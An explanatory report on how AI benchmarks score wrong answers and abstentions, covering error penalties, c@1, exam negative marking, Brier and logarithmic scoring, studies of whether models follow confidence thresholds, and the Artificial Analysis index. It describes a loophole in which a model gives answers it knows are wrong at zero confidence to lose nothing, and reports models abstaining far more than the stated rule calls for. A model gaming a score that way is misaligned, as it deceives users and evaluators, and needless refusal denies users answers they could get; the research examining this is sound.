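The right value of λ can't be calculated. Setting it at 9 treats one wrong answer as doing as much harm as nine right answers do good, which could be reasonable for questions about drug doses but would be odd for trivia questions. Ideally the penalty would match the harm that errors cause in use, but that varies with the question, the product and the person asking. A single λ also treats all errors on a test alike, so a date that is wrong by a year loses as many points as an invented court case.

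The choice of penalty can change published rankings. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used accuracy, error and abstention rates from four sets of public results to rescore models with different penalties. They found eight pairs of models that changed places at some λ below 2.3, and considered two of these crossings informative. One was at 0.041, the same point as in the SimpleQA comparison. At the other, 0.834, a model with 16% accuracy overtook one with 39%, so the more accurate model's error rate must have been about 28 percentage points higher.

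Che and colleagues acknowledge that some reversals are inevitable. Each model's score is a straight line that starts at its accuracy and falls by its error rate for every unit of the penalty λ. If the more accurate of two models also makes more errors, the lines must cross at some positive penalty. Where they cross matters more than the fact that they do. Both of the informative crossings were below 1, a penalty already in use, so a reader who deducts half a point per error would sometimes rank the models differently from one who deducts a full point.

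The penalty at which a model scores no better than it would by answering nothing also varies between models. It equals the model's accuracy divided by its error rate, and was 1.17, 1.00, 0.79 and 0.73 for four models that Che and colleagues analysed. If a publisher set the penalty at λ = 0.9, the first two models would score above zero and the other two below it, while at λ = 0.7 all four would score above zero.

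Some designers may find it easier to set a limit than a penalty. They could ask for the highest coverage a model can achieve while keeping errors below, for example, 5% of its answers, or for the fewest errors it can make while answering at least 80% of the questions. Franc and colleagues proved that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The classifier answers when its expected loss is below a cutoff, declines when it is above, and in some cases chooses at random when it is exactly at the cutoff. Someone still has to decide that 5% is acceptable, but a limit like that may be easier to discuss with customers than a value of λ.

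### Crediting unanswered questions by accuracy

Peñas and Rodrigo tried to avoid picking a number at all. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, objected that a rule with λ = 1 treats every unanswered question as if it were half right, whatever the system's performance on the rest. They proposed a measure called c@1, which credits unanswered questions at the system's own accuracy:

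c@1 = A + A × U = A × (1 + U)

Here A is accuracy and U is the share of questions left unanswered. A system that answers everything gets a score equal to its ordinary accuracy, and one that answers nothing gets 0.

Results from a 2009 question-answering competition, in which each system faced 500 questions, show how c@1 differs from accuracy. One system working in Romanian got 237 questions right and 156 wrong, and left 107 blank. Another answered everything, getting 236 right and 264 wrong. Both had an accuracy of 0.47, but their c@1 scores were 0.58 and 0.47. Two systems working in German were close on accuracy, and ranking them by c@1 reversed their order. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have a c@1 score of 0.33 and o4-mini 0.24.

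Peñas and Rodrigo also considered dividing right answers by attempted questions, but a system could then get a perfect score by answering one question it was sure of and skipping the rest. On the competition data, c@1 was slightly better than accuracy at telling systems apart. With 250 questions, 58.4% of comparisons using c@1 showed a difference at 95% confidence, compared with 55.0% for accuracy and 59.3% for the rule with λ = 1.

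However, c@1 has a confidence threshold of its own, and it depends on how good the system is. When a system answers one more question, it may gain a right answer, but it gives up the credit for a blank. On a long test, the exchange pays if

p > A/(1 + U)

For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the threshold would be 0.22/1.52, or about 14%. A model that got 80% of the questions right and left 10% unanswered would need to be about 73% sure before answering. The measure therefore rewards weak models for guessing at confidence levels where it penalizes strong ones. If both gave advice on medicines, an error by the weak model would do as much harm, so the lower threshold is hard to justify. A fixed λ is arbitrary, as Peñas and Rodrigo said, but it applies the same standard to every model.

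### What exams with negative marking show

Exam boards faced the guessing problem long before AI developers did. Frary (2025) explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* that examiners using formula scoring subtract a proportion of the wrong answers from the number of right ones, to reduce the irregularities that guessing introduces into scores. Candidates are instructed to answer even when unsure, and to skip a question only if they would be purely guessing among all the options.

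The SAT, the American college entrance test, used to work this way. It gave one point for a right answer, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong one and gave nothing for a blank, according to Math with Bad Drawings' *The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (2014). With five options per question, someone who guessed blindly on five questions would on average get one right and four wrong, for a total of zero. In the notation used here, λ was 1/4 and t was 1/5, the same as the chance that a blind guess was right. A candidate who could rule out one option had a 1 in 4 chance and gained a sixteenth of a point on average by guessing.

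This penalty is much milder than the ones in the earlier table because it has a different purpose. An exam board wants to measure what a candidate has learned, and lucky guesses distort that measurement. A wrong answer on an exam hurts nobody else. The penalty therefore depends only on the number of options. It would be close to zero for a question without options, where a blind guess almost never succeeds. A chatbot test that used the SAT's formula would still reward a great deal of guessing.

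Even as a way of measuring knowledge, formula scoring had mixed support. Lord (1962), in *Formula Scoring and Validity*, calculated that dropping it usually lowered a test's validity (how well scores correlate with what the test should predict) only a little. But the loss was not always small when Lord expressed it as the number of questions that formula scoring could save. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, rejected the assumption that candidates either know an answer or guess at random, calling it "usually totally implausible". Under a different assumption, formula scoring was clearly better, but Lord called for studies to test that assumption.

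The main fairness objection to penalties is that they lower cautious people's scores. A candidate who dislikes risk may leave a question blank even when answering would raise their expected score. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, studied what happened when Chile's national college entrance exam stopped penalising wrong answers. Women had skipped considerably more questions than men, and the change reduced that gap. It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among the strongest candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

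Other studies found less harm from penalties. Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or Miss?*, estimated from Turkish university entrance results that women and high-ability candidates were significantly more averse to risk, but that this had only a small effect on scores. They concluded that the gain in precision made a case for negative marking. Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which questions carried penalties in a microeconomics exam taken by more than 500 students at a Spanish university. Women did better than men on questions with and without penalties, and by a wider margin on those with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores.

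All three studies find that attitudes to risk affect who leaves questions blank. Their estimates of how much this lowers scores differ, and the different settings could explain some of that. The Chilean result is more persuasive about high-stakes tests than a result from a single university course, because it comes from a change to a real national exam.

How examiners present a rule may also matter to people. Giving credit for blanks and penalising errors are equivalent for anyone who cares only about the expected score, but *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that they are not equivalent for risk-averse candidates. Another approach, elimination testing, gives credit for partial knowledge by having students mark the options they believe are wrong instead of choosing one as right. According to *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing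 and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, the share of students who left at least one question blank was on average 28.3% lower than under negative marking.

The College Board gave other reasons for dropping the SAT's penalty for wrong answers. In announcing the change to the redesigned test, the College Board (2014) called counting only right answers a "simpler, more transparent model" and encouraged students to answer every question. Education Week (2014) reported that the change was meant to take some of the strategy out of test-taking.

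That reasoning is also the best case for binary grading of AI models. If every model answers every question, differences in willingness to guess disappear, and the score measures knowledge alone. This works for a student, who stops guessing after the exam, but a language model that learns to guess on tests may go on guessing when customers ask it questions. Caution is also fairer to grade in a model than in a person, because the developer can change it. But a model that abstains below 90% confidence will lose points on a test with a threshold of 50%, just as a nervous student does. On each question where it has a 70% chance of being right, it gives up an average of 0.4 points by abstaining.

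### Would users accept more "I don't know" answers?

Error penalties could also push developers toward models that people don't want to use. Someone whose chatbot declines to guess on five of ten questions may well switch to one that answers all ten. The developer would then have a better test score but fewer customers, and the people who switched would see more errors than before.

How much users would lose when a model abstains depends on the confidence threshold. On SimpleQA, o4-mini attempted 51 more questions per hundred than gpt-5-thinking-mini and got 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Few people would miss the extra answers if they knew how often they were wrong. But with a 90% threshold, a model with an 80% chance of being right on each of ten questions would withhold about eight right answers to avoid two wrong ones, and someone settling a bet might reasonably want all ten.

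The threshold doesn't have to be the same for every question, though. Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, who worked on the OpenAI research, suggested in a talk that the penalty should be set according to a target level of confidence "which could change depending on the context". A model might answer film trivia when it was 30% sure, but questions about drug interactions only when it was more than 95% sure. Tests would then use several penalties and state in the prompt which one applied.

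This reply works only if the model can tell how much is at stake. Two people may ask the same question about a medicine, one out of curiosity and the other before taking it. Varying the threshold also leaves the model with only two choices, to answer or to say nothing, while a person would often offer a best guess and say how sure they were. A score with three outcomes gives no credit for expressing that uncertainty, so under the penalty rule a hedged guess that is wrong loses as many points as a confident one.

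## Scoring stated confidence, and whether models follow the rules they are given

A test can give credit for expressing uncertainty by asking the model for an answer and the probability that the answer is right. The model then never has to abstain, because whoever uses the answer can decide whether the probability is high enough. This works only if the model gets the best expected score by reporting its real chance of being right.

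### Strictly proper scoring rules

Each answer has a stated confidence c, from 0 to 1, and a result Y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An obvious score, 1 − |Y − c|, rewards exaggerated confidence. It gives c points for a right answer and 1 − c for a wrong one, so a model with a 70% chance of being right would average 0.58 points with a stated confidence of 0.7 and 0.70 points with a stated confidence of 1.

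*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if forecasters cannot raise their expected score by reporting something other than their true belief. The rule is strictly proper if any other report lowers the expected score.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It deducts (Y − c)². If the true probability of being right is p, the expected deduction is

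p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c² = (c − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (c − p)² is zero only when c equals p. With p at 0.7, reporting 70% loses 0.21 points on average, reporting 50% loses 0.25 and reporting 100% loses 0.30.

The logarithmic score, which gives log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, is also strictly proper. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily.

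| Stated confidence in a wrong answer | Brier deduction | Logarithmic deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Unlimited |

If a benchmark's answer key contains a few mistakes, a model that is certain of the correct answers could lose an unlimited number of points under the logarithmic score, whereas it would lose one point per mistake under the Brier score.

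There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and the statistician Leonard Savage described their general form in 1971. Each rule has a curve that bends upward and shows an honest forecaster's expected score at each probability. For the Brier score, the curve is −p(1 − p). The expected score from reporting c follows the straight line that touches the curve at c. Everywhere else the line lies below the curve, so a forecaster whose true probability isn't c would expect a higher score from reporting that true probability. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) places Savage's work in a decade when researchers developed these rules for meteorology, economics and psychology.

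Rescaling a proper score can make it improper, so that forecasters gain by misreporting their confidence. Meteorologists often publish skill scores, which are rescaled so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, although for the Brier version the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. A leaderboard that rescaled confidence scores against other models before adding them to a composite could also make them improper, but with thousands of questions this would hardly matter.

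### How error penalties lead to the Brier score

The Brier score also follows from the error penalties in the previous section, where a penalty of λ means that answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above a threshold t. Multiplying every score by 1 − t makes a right answer worth 1 − t and a wrong one −t, without changing the threshold. It also keeps the strictest users from dominating an average, since the original penalty at a threshold of 99% is 99 points.

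Suppose each user sees an answer only if the stated confidence c is at least as high as that user's threshold t. The answer then scores Y − t for users who see it and 0 for the rest. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, average this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

∫₀ᶜ (Y − t) dt = Yc − c²/2

The integral stops at c because users with higher thresholds never see the answer. Since Y is either 0 or 1, Y² equals Y, and doubling the result gives

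2Yc − c² = Y − (Y − c)²

When doubled, this score is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier deduction. Before doubling, an answer given with 80% confidence gains 0.48 if it is right and loses 0.32 if it is wrong.

One confidence report can therefore serve both someone settling a bet, who might accept a 30% chance of being right, and a pharmacist, who needs 95%. The test's designer no longer has to choose a single λ but must decide how much weight to give each threshold. Equal weights produce the Brier score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts extra weight on very low and very high thresholds, which produces a version of the logarithmic score. Putting all the weight on one threshold brings back the ordinary error penalty, where all that matters about c is whether it is above or below that threshold.

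### The zero-confidence loophole

A model scored only on its stated confidence can get full marks without answering anything correctly. Under the Brier score, a model that has probability p of being right and reports p as its confidence loses p(1 − p) points on average, which is zero when p is 0 or 1. A model could give an answer it knows is wrong to every question, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, while a model that tried to answer and accurately stated 50% confidence would lose 0.25 points per question on average.

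Adding a point for each right answer closes the loophole. The expected score for an honest report becomes p − p(1 − p), or p², so the model scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues proved this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and used the combined score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher reward.

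The logarithmic score doesn't work the same way because its deductions have no limit. Even with a point for being right, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would average 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0, would still do better.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table compares their reward with the usual one, which depends only on whether the answer is right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

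| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers plus Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, adding the Brier term to the reward lowered accuracy by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The model rewarded only for right answers was wrong on 37% of the questions, and its calibration error was about 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. Prompting that model to reason about its uncertainty lowered the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

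The results were weaker elsewhere. On unfamiliar tests, the calibration error was 0.21, so stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. In mathematics, the new reward cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10, but so did a separate classifier trained to predict which answers were right. He and colleagues also found that a model they trained with the same reward stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, which is too coarse to distinguish between a user who needs 92% confidence and one who needs 97%.

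### Confidence in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, prompts models to state their confidence in each answer. Headline rankings use accuracy, so reporting that confidence honestly does not raise a model's rank.

Three hypothetical models each get 40% of the questions right. Model G always states 90% confidence and model H always states 40%. Model I states 80% on half of the questions, where it is right 70% of the time, and 20% on the other half, where it is right 10% of the time.

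| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy minus Brier deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 40% | 0.50 | −0.09 |
| H | 40% | 0 | 0.16 |
| I | 40% | 0.10 | 0.24 |

All three tie on accuracy. Ranking them by calibration error would put H first, although its confidence doesn't help users tell good answers from bad ones. The combined score puts I first and can be computed from data the test already collects.

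### Do models follow a threshold in the prompt?

Benchmarks can also keep the option to abstain and state the scoring rule in the prompt, as OpenAI's researchers proposed. A model can then adjust to the penalty, if it is able to. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of training in each of four families: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3.

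The prompts told the models that abstaining would score t and that they should abstain if their probability of being right was below t. Right answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0. Moon varied t on 500 short factual questions and, in half the conditions, added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

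| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect on abstention, which fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should never make a model answer more often. On average, the checkpoints declined 13.5% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one. One checkpoint did this on 40% of the questions.

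Abstention could hardly rise from 93%. A model that gave almost all its answers less than a 50% chance of being correct would also be right to abstain at every threshold, but such beliefs would have been far too pessimistic. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, recalibrated the resulting probabilities against the correct answers and applied the threshold outside the model. At t = 0.5, this filter let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. Moon also tested four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the added line, which left them plenty of room to abstain more. Raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

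The models might have been able to apply the rule but unable to estimate how likely they were to be right. To check, Moon showed them their own answers to 50 questions along with a probability of being right, such as 80%, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Poor estimates of their own accuracy are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although some checkpoints gave their own judgement about as much weight as the stated probability. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold increased their abstention by only about 3 points when they had to judge their own answers.

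The added line both mentioned abstention and restricted the form of the reply, so either could have caused the jump. Results from other prompts at t = 0.75 suggest that mentioning abstention mattered more. Asking only for brevity reduced abstention to 9%, while allowing the model to abstain, without giving a threshold, raised it to 55%.

A benchmark designer who introduced an error penalty and the words "I abstain" at the same time could easily mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the penalty. Moon recommends reporting how often models abstain, whether they respond to the threshold and which questions they answer. Running each test at two or more thresholds would be an easy way to check whether models respond to the threshold.

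### Larger models respond, but not accurately

Some larger models do abstain more when the prompt sets a higher threshold. Moon notes that four frontier models did so in a case study by the researchers behind OpenAI's article on hallucination. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that never answered.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice. They raised the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. All four models took account of their confidence. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%, although the instructions called for an answer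 at any threshold below 80%. By Moon's account, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, although a random guess among the four options would be right 25% of the time.

The prompt's wording also affected how often Gemma abstained. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time when the threshold was 100%. That was reasonable for studying how Gemma uses confidence, but it gives little evidence of what Gemma would do with a benchmark's standard prompt.

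Size may not be the main reason these results differ from Moon's. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to estimate their confidence before deciding, and described abstaining as asking another model for advice. In Moon's tests with the added line, two OLMo models with 32 billion parameters changed their abstention by only about a point between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

Models seem to have a usable internal signal of confidence. When Kumaran and colleagues strengthened or weakened the pattern of activity associated with confidence inside Gemma, its abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%. The harder part may be comparing that signal with a number in the prompt.

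### Training models to follow a threshold

Wu and colleagues tried to teach this skill by putting random thresholds in the prompts and penalising errors accordingly. Their 4-billion-parameter model abstained about equally often at every threshold.

He and colleagues trace the failure to the training algorithm, GRPO. It samples several responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, the division cancels the size of the penalty. A nine-point penalty for a mistake then has the same effect on training as a one-point penalty. The same happens in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, and few groups contained all three outcomes.

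He and colleagues removed the division and gradually reduced the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. As the requested threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter model increased its abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. A small model can therefore learn to respond to thresholds, but 81% is short of the 90% requested. On SimpleQA Verified, both this model and a larger one missed the target accuracy by more than 36 points on average.

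Moon's attempt with a different training method was less successful. After training at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, OLMo 3 answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, although it should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises. At 0.75 it answered only 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to more than 90%.

Developers can avoid the problem by applying the threshold outside the model, as Moon's filter did. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate selector to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to show. On TriviaQA, it showed 30.9% of the answers, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on the model's own confidence, and reduced the error rate among the answers shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. But an external threshold works only as well as the confidence estimates it uses. On another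 set of questions, the selector scored worse than showing nothing. Moon's filter had the same weakness at a threshold of 0.75 when calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, which includes more obscure facts.

### When error penalties train a model to say nothing

Che and colleagues explain how training directly on an error penalty can also make a model stop answering questions it knows. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its training questions and a 20% chance on the rest, and loses 4.5 points for each error. The confidence threshold is then about 82%, so the model should answer the easier half and abstain on the rest, for an average of 0.225 points per question. If it starts by answering everything, it loses an average of about 1.5 points per question.

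Training therefore pushes the model to answer less. Because its tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, it also starts to abstain on the easy ones. Once it almost never answers, it hardly ever earns the rewards that would teach it to answer them again. In Che and colleagues' analysis, the training signal for each question is proportional to

a × (1 − a)

where a is the probability of answering. This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times.

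Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should prevent this drift, but its pull contains the same factor and so fades with the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.5 toward zero, so a developer watching only that number would think training was going well.

The model collapses only if answering every question in the training set loses points overall. With a penalty of 1 in the same example, answering everything would gain 0.1 points per question, and the model would not collapse. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1 when answers become rare. This moves the threshold to 50%, whatever the designer intended.

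Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models using TriviaQA and PopQA. In three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they followed 500 questions that it could usually answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions as a control, the median stayed at 1.000.

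A version with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering within ten steps. It gave no answers for about 6,000 steps and then began answering most of the questions again, though its average probability of answering reached only 0.65. Che and colleagues ran this experiment once, so the timing of the recovery is uncertain.

To fix this, they make the model answer every training question and report its confidence, and they apply a threshold only when people use the model. The reward combines a Brier term with a bonus for right answers, as in Damani and colleagues' work, but the bonus is 2 points instead of 1. With a bonus of 1, the expected reward is p², where p is the model's chance of being right. That curve is almost flat near zero, so small improvements on questions the model nearly always gets wrong add little reward.

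With this reward, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered after applying the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The larger model finished with 94% accuracy and answered 98% of the questions.

These experiments show that the collapse can happen, but they don't establish how common it is. Che and colleagues built training sets that met the conditions for it and made the model choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse. They acknowledge that other researchers have trained with a penalty of 1 and reduced errors without runaway refusal. Thresholds as high as 0.9 didn't cause a collapse in the experiments by He and colleagues, perhaps because the team mixed them with much lower ones.

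The remedy also needs more testing, because Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal activity with a linear probe, a simple statistical model, whereas a benchmark would normally ask the model to state it in words. Damani and colleagues trained their model to do that with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the approach could work with stated confidence too.

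## A worked case: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests, one of which, AA-Omniscience, penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis publishes the index's weights and formulas, so readers can calculate the minimum confidence at which answering one more question raises a model's index score. This threshold varies by model and is above 100% for the current AA-Omniscience leader, so even a correct answer can lower that model's index score.

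### What AA-Omniscience measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. Each question has a single short answer, such as a name, a date or a number.

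Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. The prompt tells them to give only the answer and says that admitting they don't know is better than answering incorrectly, but it doesn't mention a penalty or a threshold. Another model gives each reply one of four grades. The examples below are for a question about the heating value of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place.

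| Grade | Example reply | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 | 1 |
| Partially correct | 25 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 28.0 | −1 |
| Not attempted | The model is not certain without checking a source | 0 |

The grading instructions also cover hedged guesses. In one example, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology, and the model answers that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grade is "not attempted", even though Ginet is the right answer. A tentative guess therefore neither earns nor loses a point if the model also says that it doesn't know.

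The main result is the Net Score, which the firm originally called the Omniscience Index:

Net Score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

This is an error penalty of λ = 1, so answering raises a model's expected score when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. The firm also reports accuracy (A) and the hallucination rate (H), which is wrong answers divided by all the questions the model didn't get right.

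At launch, a model that answered nothing would have scored 0 on the Net Score and ranked fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point per error, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering to one third. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in those first results, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but guessed less, so it took first place with a Net Score of 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, but it got 16% of the questions right, for a Net Score of about −6.

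In October 2026 the firm replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis says it removed the 600 questions it had made public and others that had become too easy, corrected some and added new ones. Most models scored lower as a result, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The firm also released a new public sample. Across 86 models, Net Scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, so the sample seems to represent the whole test well.

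### Its weight in the index

The index averages scores from four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Raschka, who adds the index to a gallery of model designs, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general, for a total of 26.0.

AA-Omniscience belongs to the general category. The index uses its accuracy (A) and non-hallucination rate (1 − H) as separate components rather than using its Net Score. The firm has changed the two components' weights twice since adding them.

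| Index version | In use | Accuracy | Non-hallucination | Ratio of weights (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 and earlier | Until December 2025 | Not included | Not included | |
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 1 |
| 4.1 and 4.1.1 | June to September 2026 | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| 4.2 to 5.0.1 | From September 2026 | 10% | 5% | 2 |

The figures for version 4.0 come from VentureBeat. The calculations below use the weights of version 5.0.1. Version 5.0.2 has since appeared and also has nine tests.

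Artificial Analysis (2026) described version 4.1 as a shift toward agentic tasks. That could explain why the two components' combined share fell from 12.5% to 12%, but not why accuracy now counted twice as much as avoiding hallucinations. The share later rose to 15%, likely because Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight in version 4.2 to tests with private questions, to prevent gaming, and 90% of the AA-Omniscience questions were private at the time.

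*AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of the test, explains why the firm penalises guesses. Like OpenAI, the firm argues that tests encourage guessing when they don't penalise errors. It considers guessing most harmful on factual questions, because a model should never make facts up, whereas an attempt to code a new feature can be useful even if it might not work. Jackson and colleagues add that accuracy shows how much a model knows and allows comparison with other benchmarks, while the hallucination rate shows users how likely the model is to answer wrongly when it doesn't know the right answer.

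These are good reasons to publish both numbers, but they don't show that adding them is better than using the Net Score, which also penalises guesses. Adding them may have practical advantages, since both components run from 0 to 100, while the Net Score can be negative, and the firm can adjust the two weights independently. But it also changes when a model should answer.

### How sure a model must be

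The threshold for the index follows from the weights and the two formulas, though it is not an official figure. Suppose a model answers one more question instead of leaving it blank, and has probability p of being right.

When a model answers a question it would otherwise have declined, its hallucination rate rises whether the answer is right or wrong. A wrong answer adds one error. A right answer raises accuracy, but it also removes one question from the rate's denominator, so the same number of errors makes up a larger share of the remaining questions.

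On a test with n questions, the effects are approximately:

| Result | Change in accuracy | Change in hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1/n | H/(1 − A) × 1/n |
| Wrong | 0 | 1/(1 − A) × 1/n |

With r as the weight on accuracy divided by the weight on non-hallucination, the expected change in the index is proportional to

p × [r(1 − A) − H] − (1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than

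p* = 1/[r(1 − A) + (1 − H)]

Under the current weights, a model that gets half the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50% should answer when it is more than 67% sure. The table gives this threshold, p*, for other models. Under the Net Score, the threshold would be 50% in every row.

| Accuracy | Hallucination rate | p* with equal weights (version 4.0) | p* with accuracy counting double (current) |
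|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 30% | 67% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 90% | 167% | 91% |
| 79% | 57% | 157% | 118% |

The threshold rises with the hallucination rate, which makes some sense because a model that guesses a lot gains more by holding back, while a very cautious one gains more by answering. The threshold also rises with accuracy, which is harder to defend because, as with c@1, a strong model has to be much surer than a weak one before it answers.

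The difficulty of the questions also affects the threshold. Suppose 40 of every 100 questions were removed, all of them easy ones that the model in the last row gets right. Its accuracy would fall from 79% to 65%, but its hallucination rate would stay the same, because that rate excludes questions the model gets right. Its threshold would fall from 118% to 89%, although the model's knowledge has not changed. Removing saturated questions, as the firm did in version 1.1, therefore makes the index more favourable to answering.

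### When a right answer lowers the index

The last row of the table describes Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis gives it an accuracy of 79% and a Net Score of 67, so it must get about 12% of the questions wrong. The remaining 9% are abstentions or partial answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/21, or about 57%.

The next table shows what happens to its scores if one answer in every hundred changes.

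| Change | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Effect on the index | Effect on the Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An abstention becomes a right answer | 80% | 60.0% | −0.04 | +1 |
| An abstention becomes a wrong answer | 79% | 61.9% | −0.24 | −1 |
| A wrong answer becomes a right one | 80% | 55.0% | +0.21 | +2 |
| A wrong answer becomes an abstention | 79% | 52.4% | +0.24 | +1 |

In the first row, the extra accuracy adds 0.10 points to the index, but the higher hallucination rate subtracts 0.14. The last two rows show that when Fable 5.2 gets a question wrong, its developer would gain slightly more from teaching it to say "I don't know" than from teaching it the answer.

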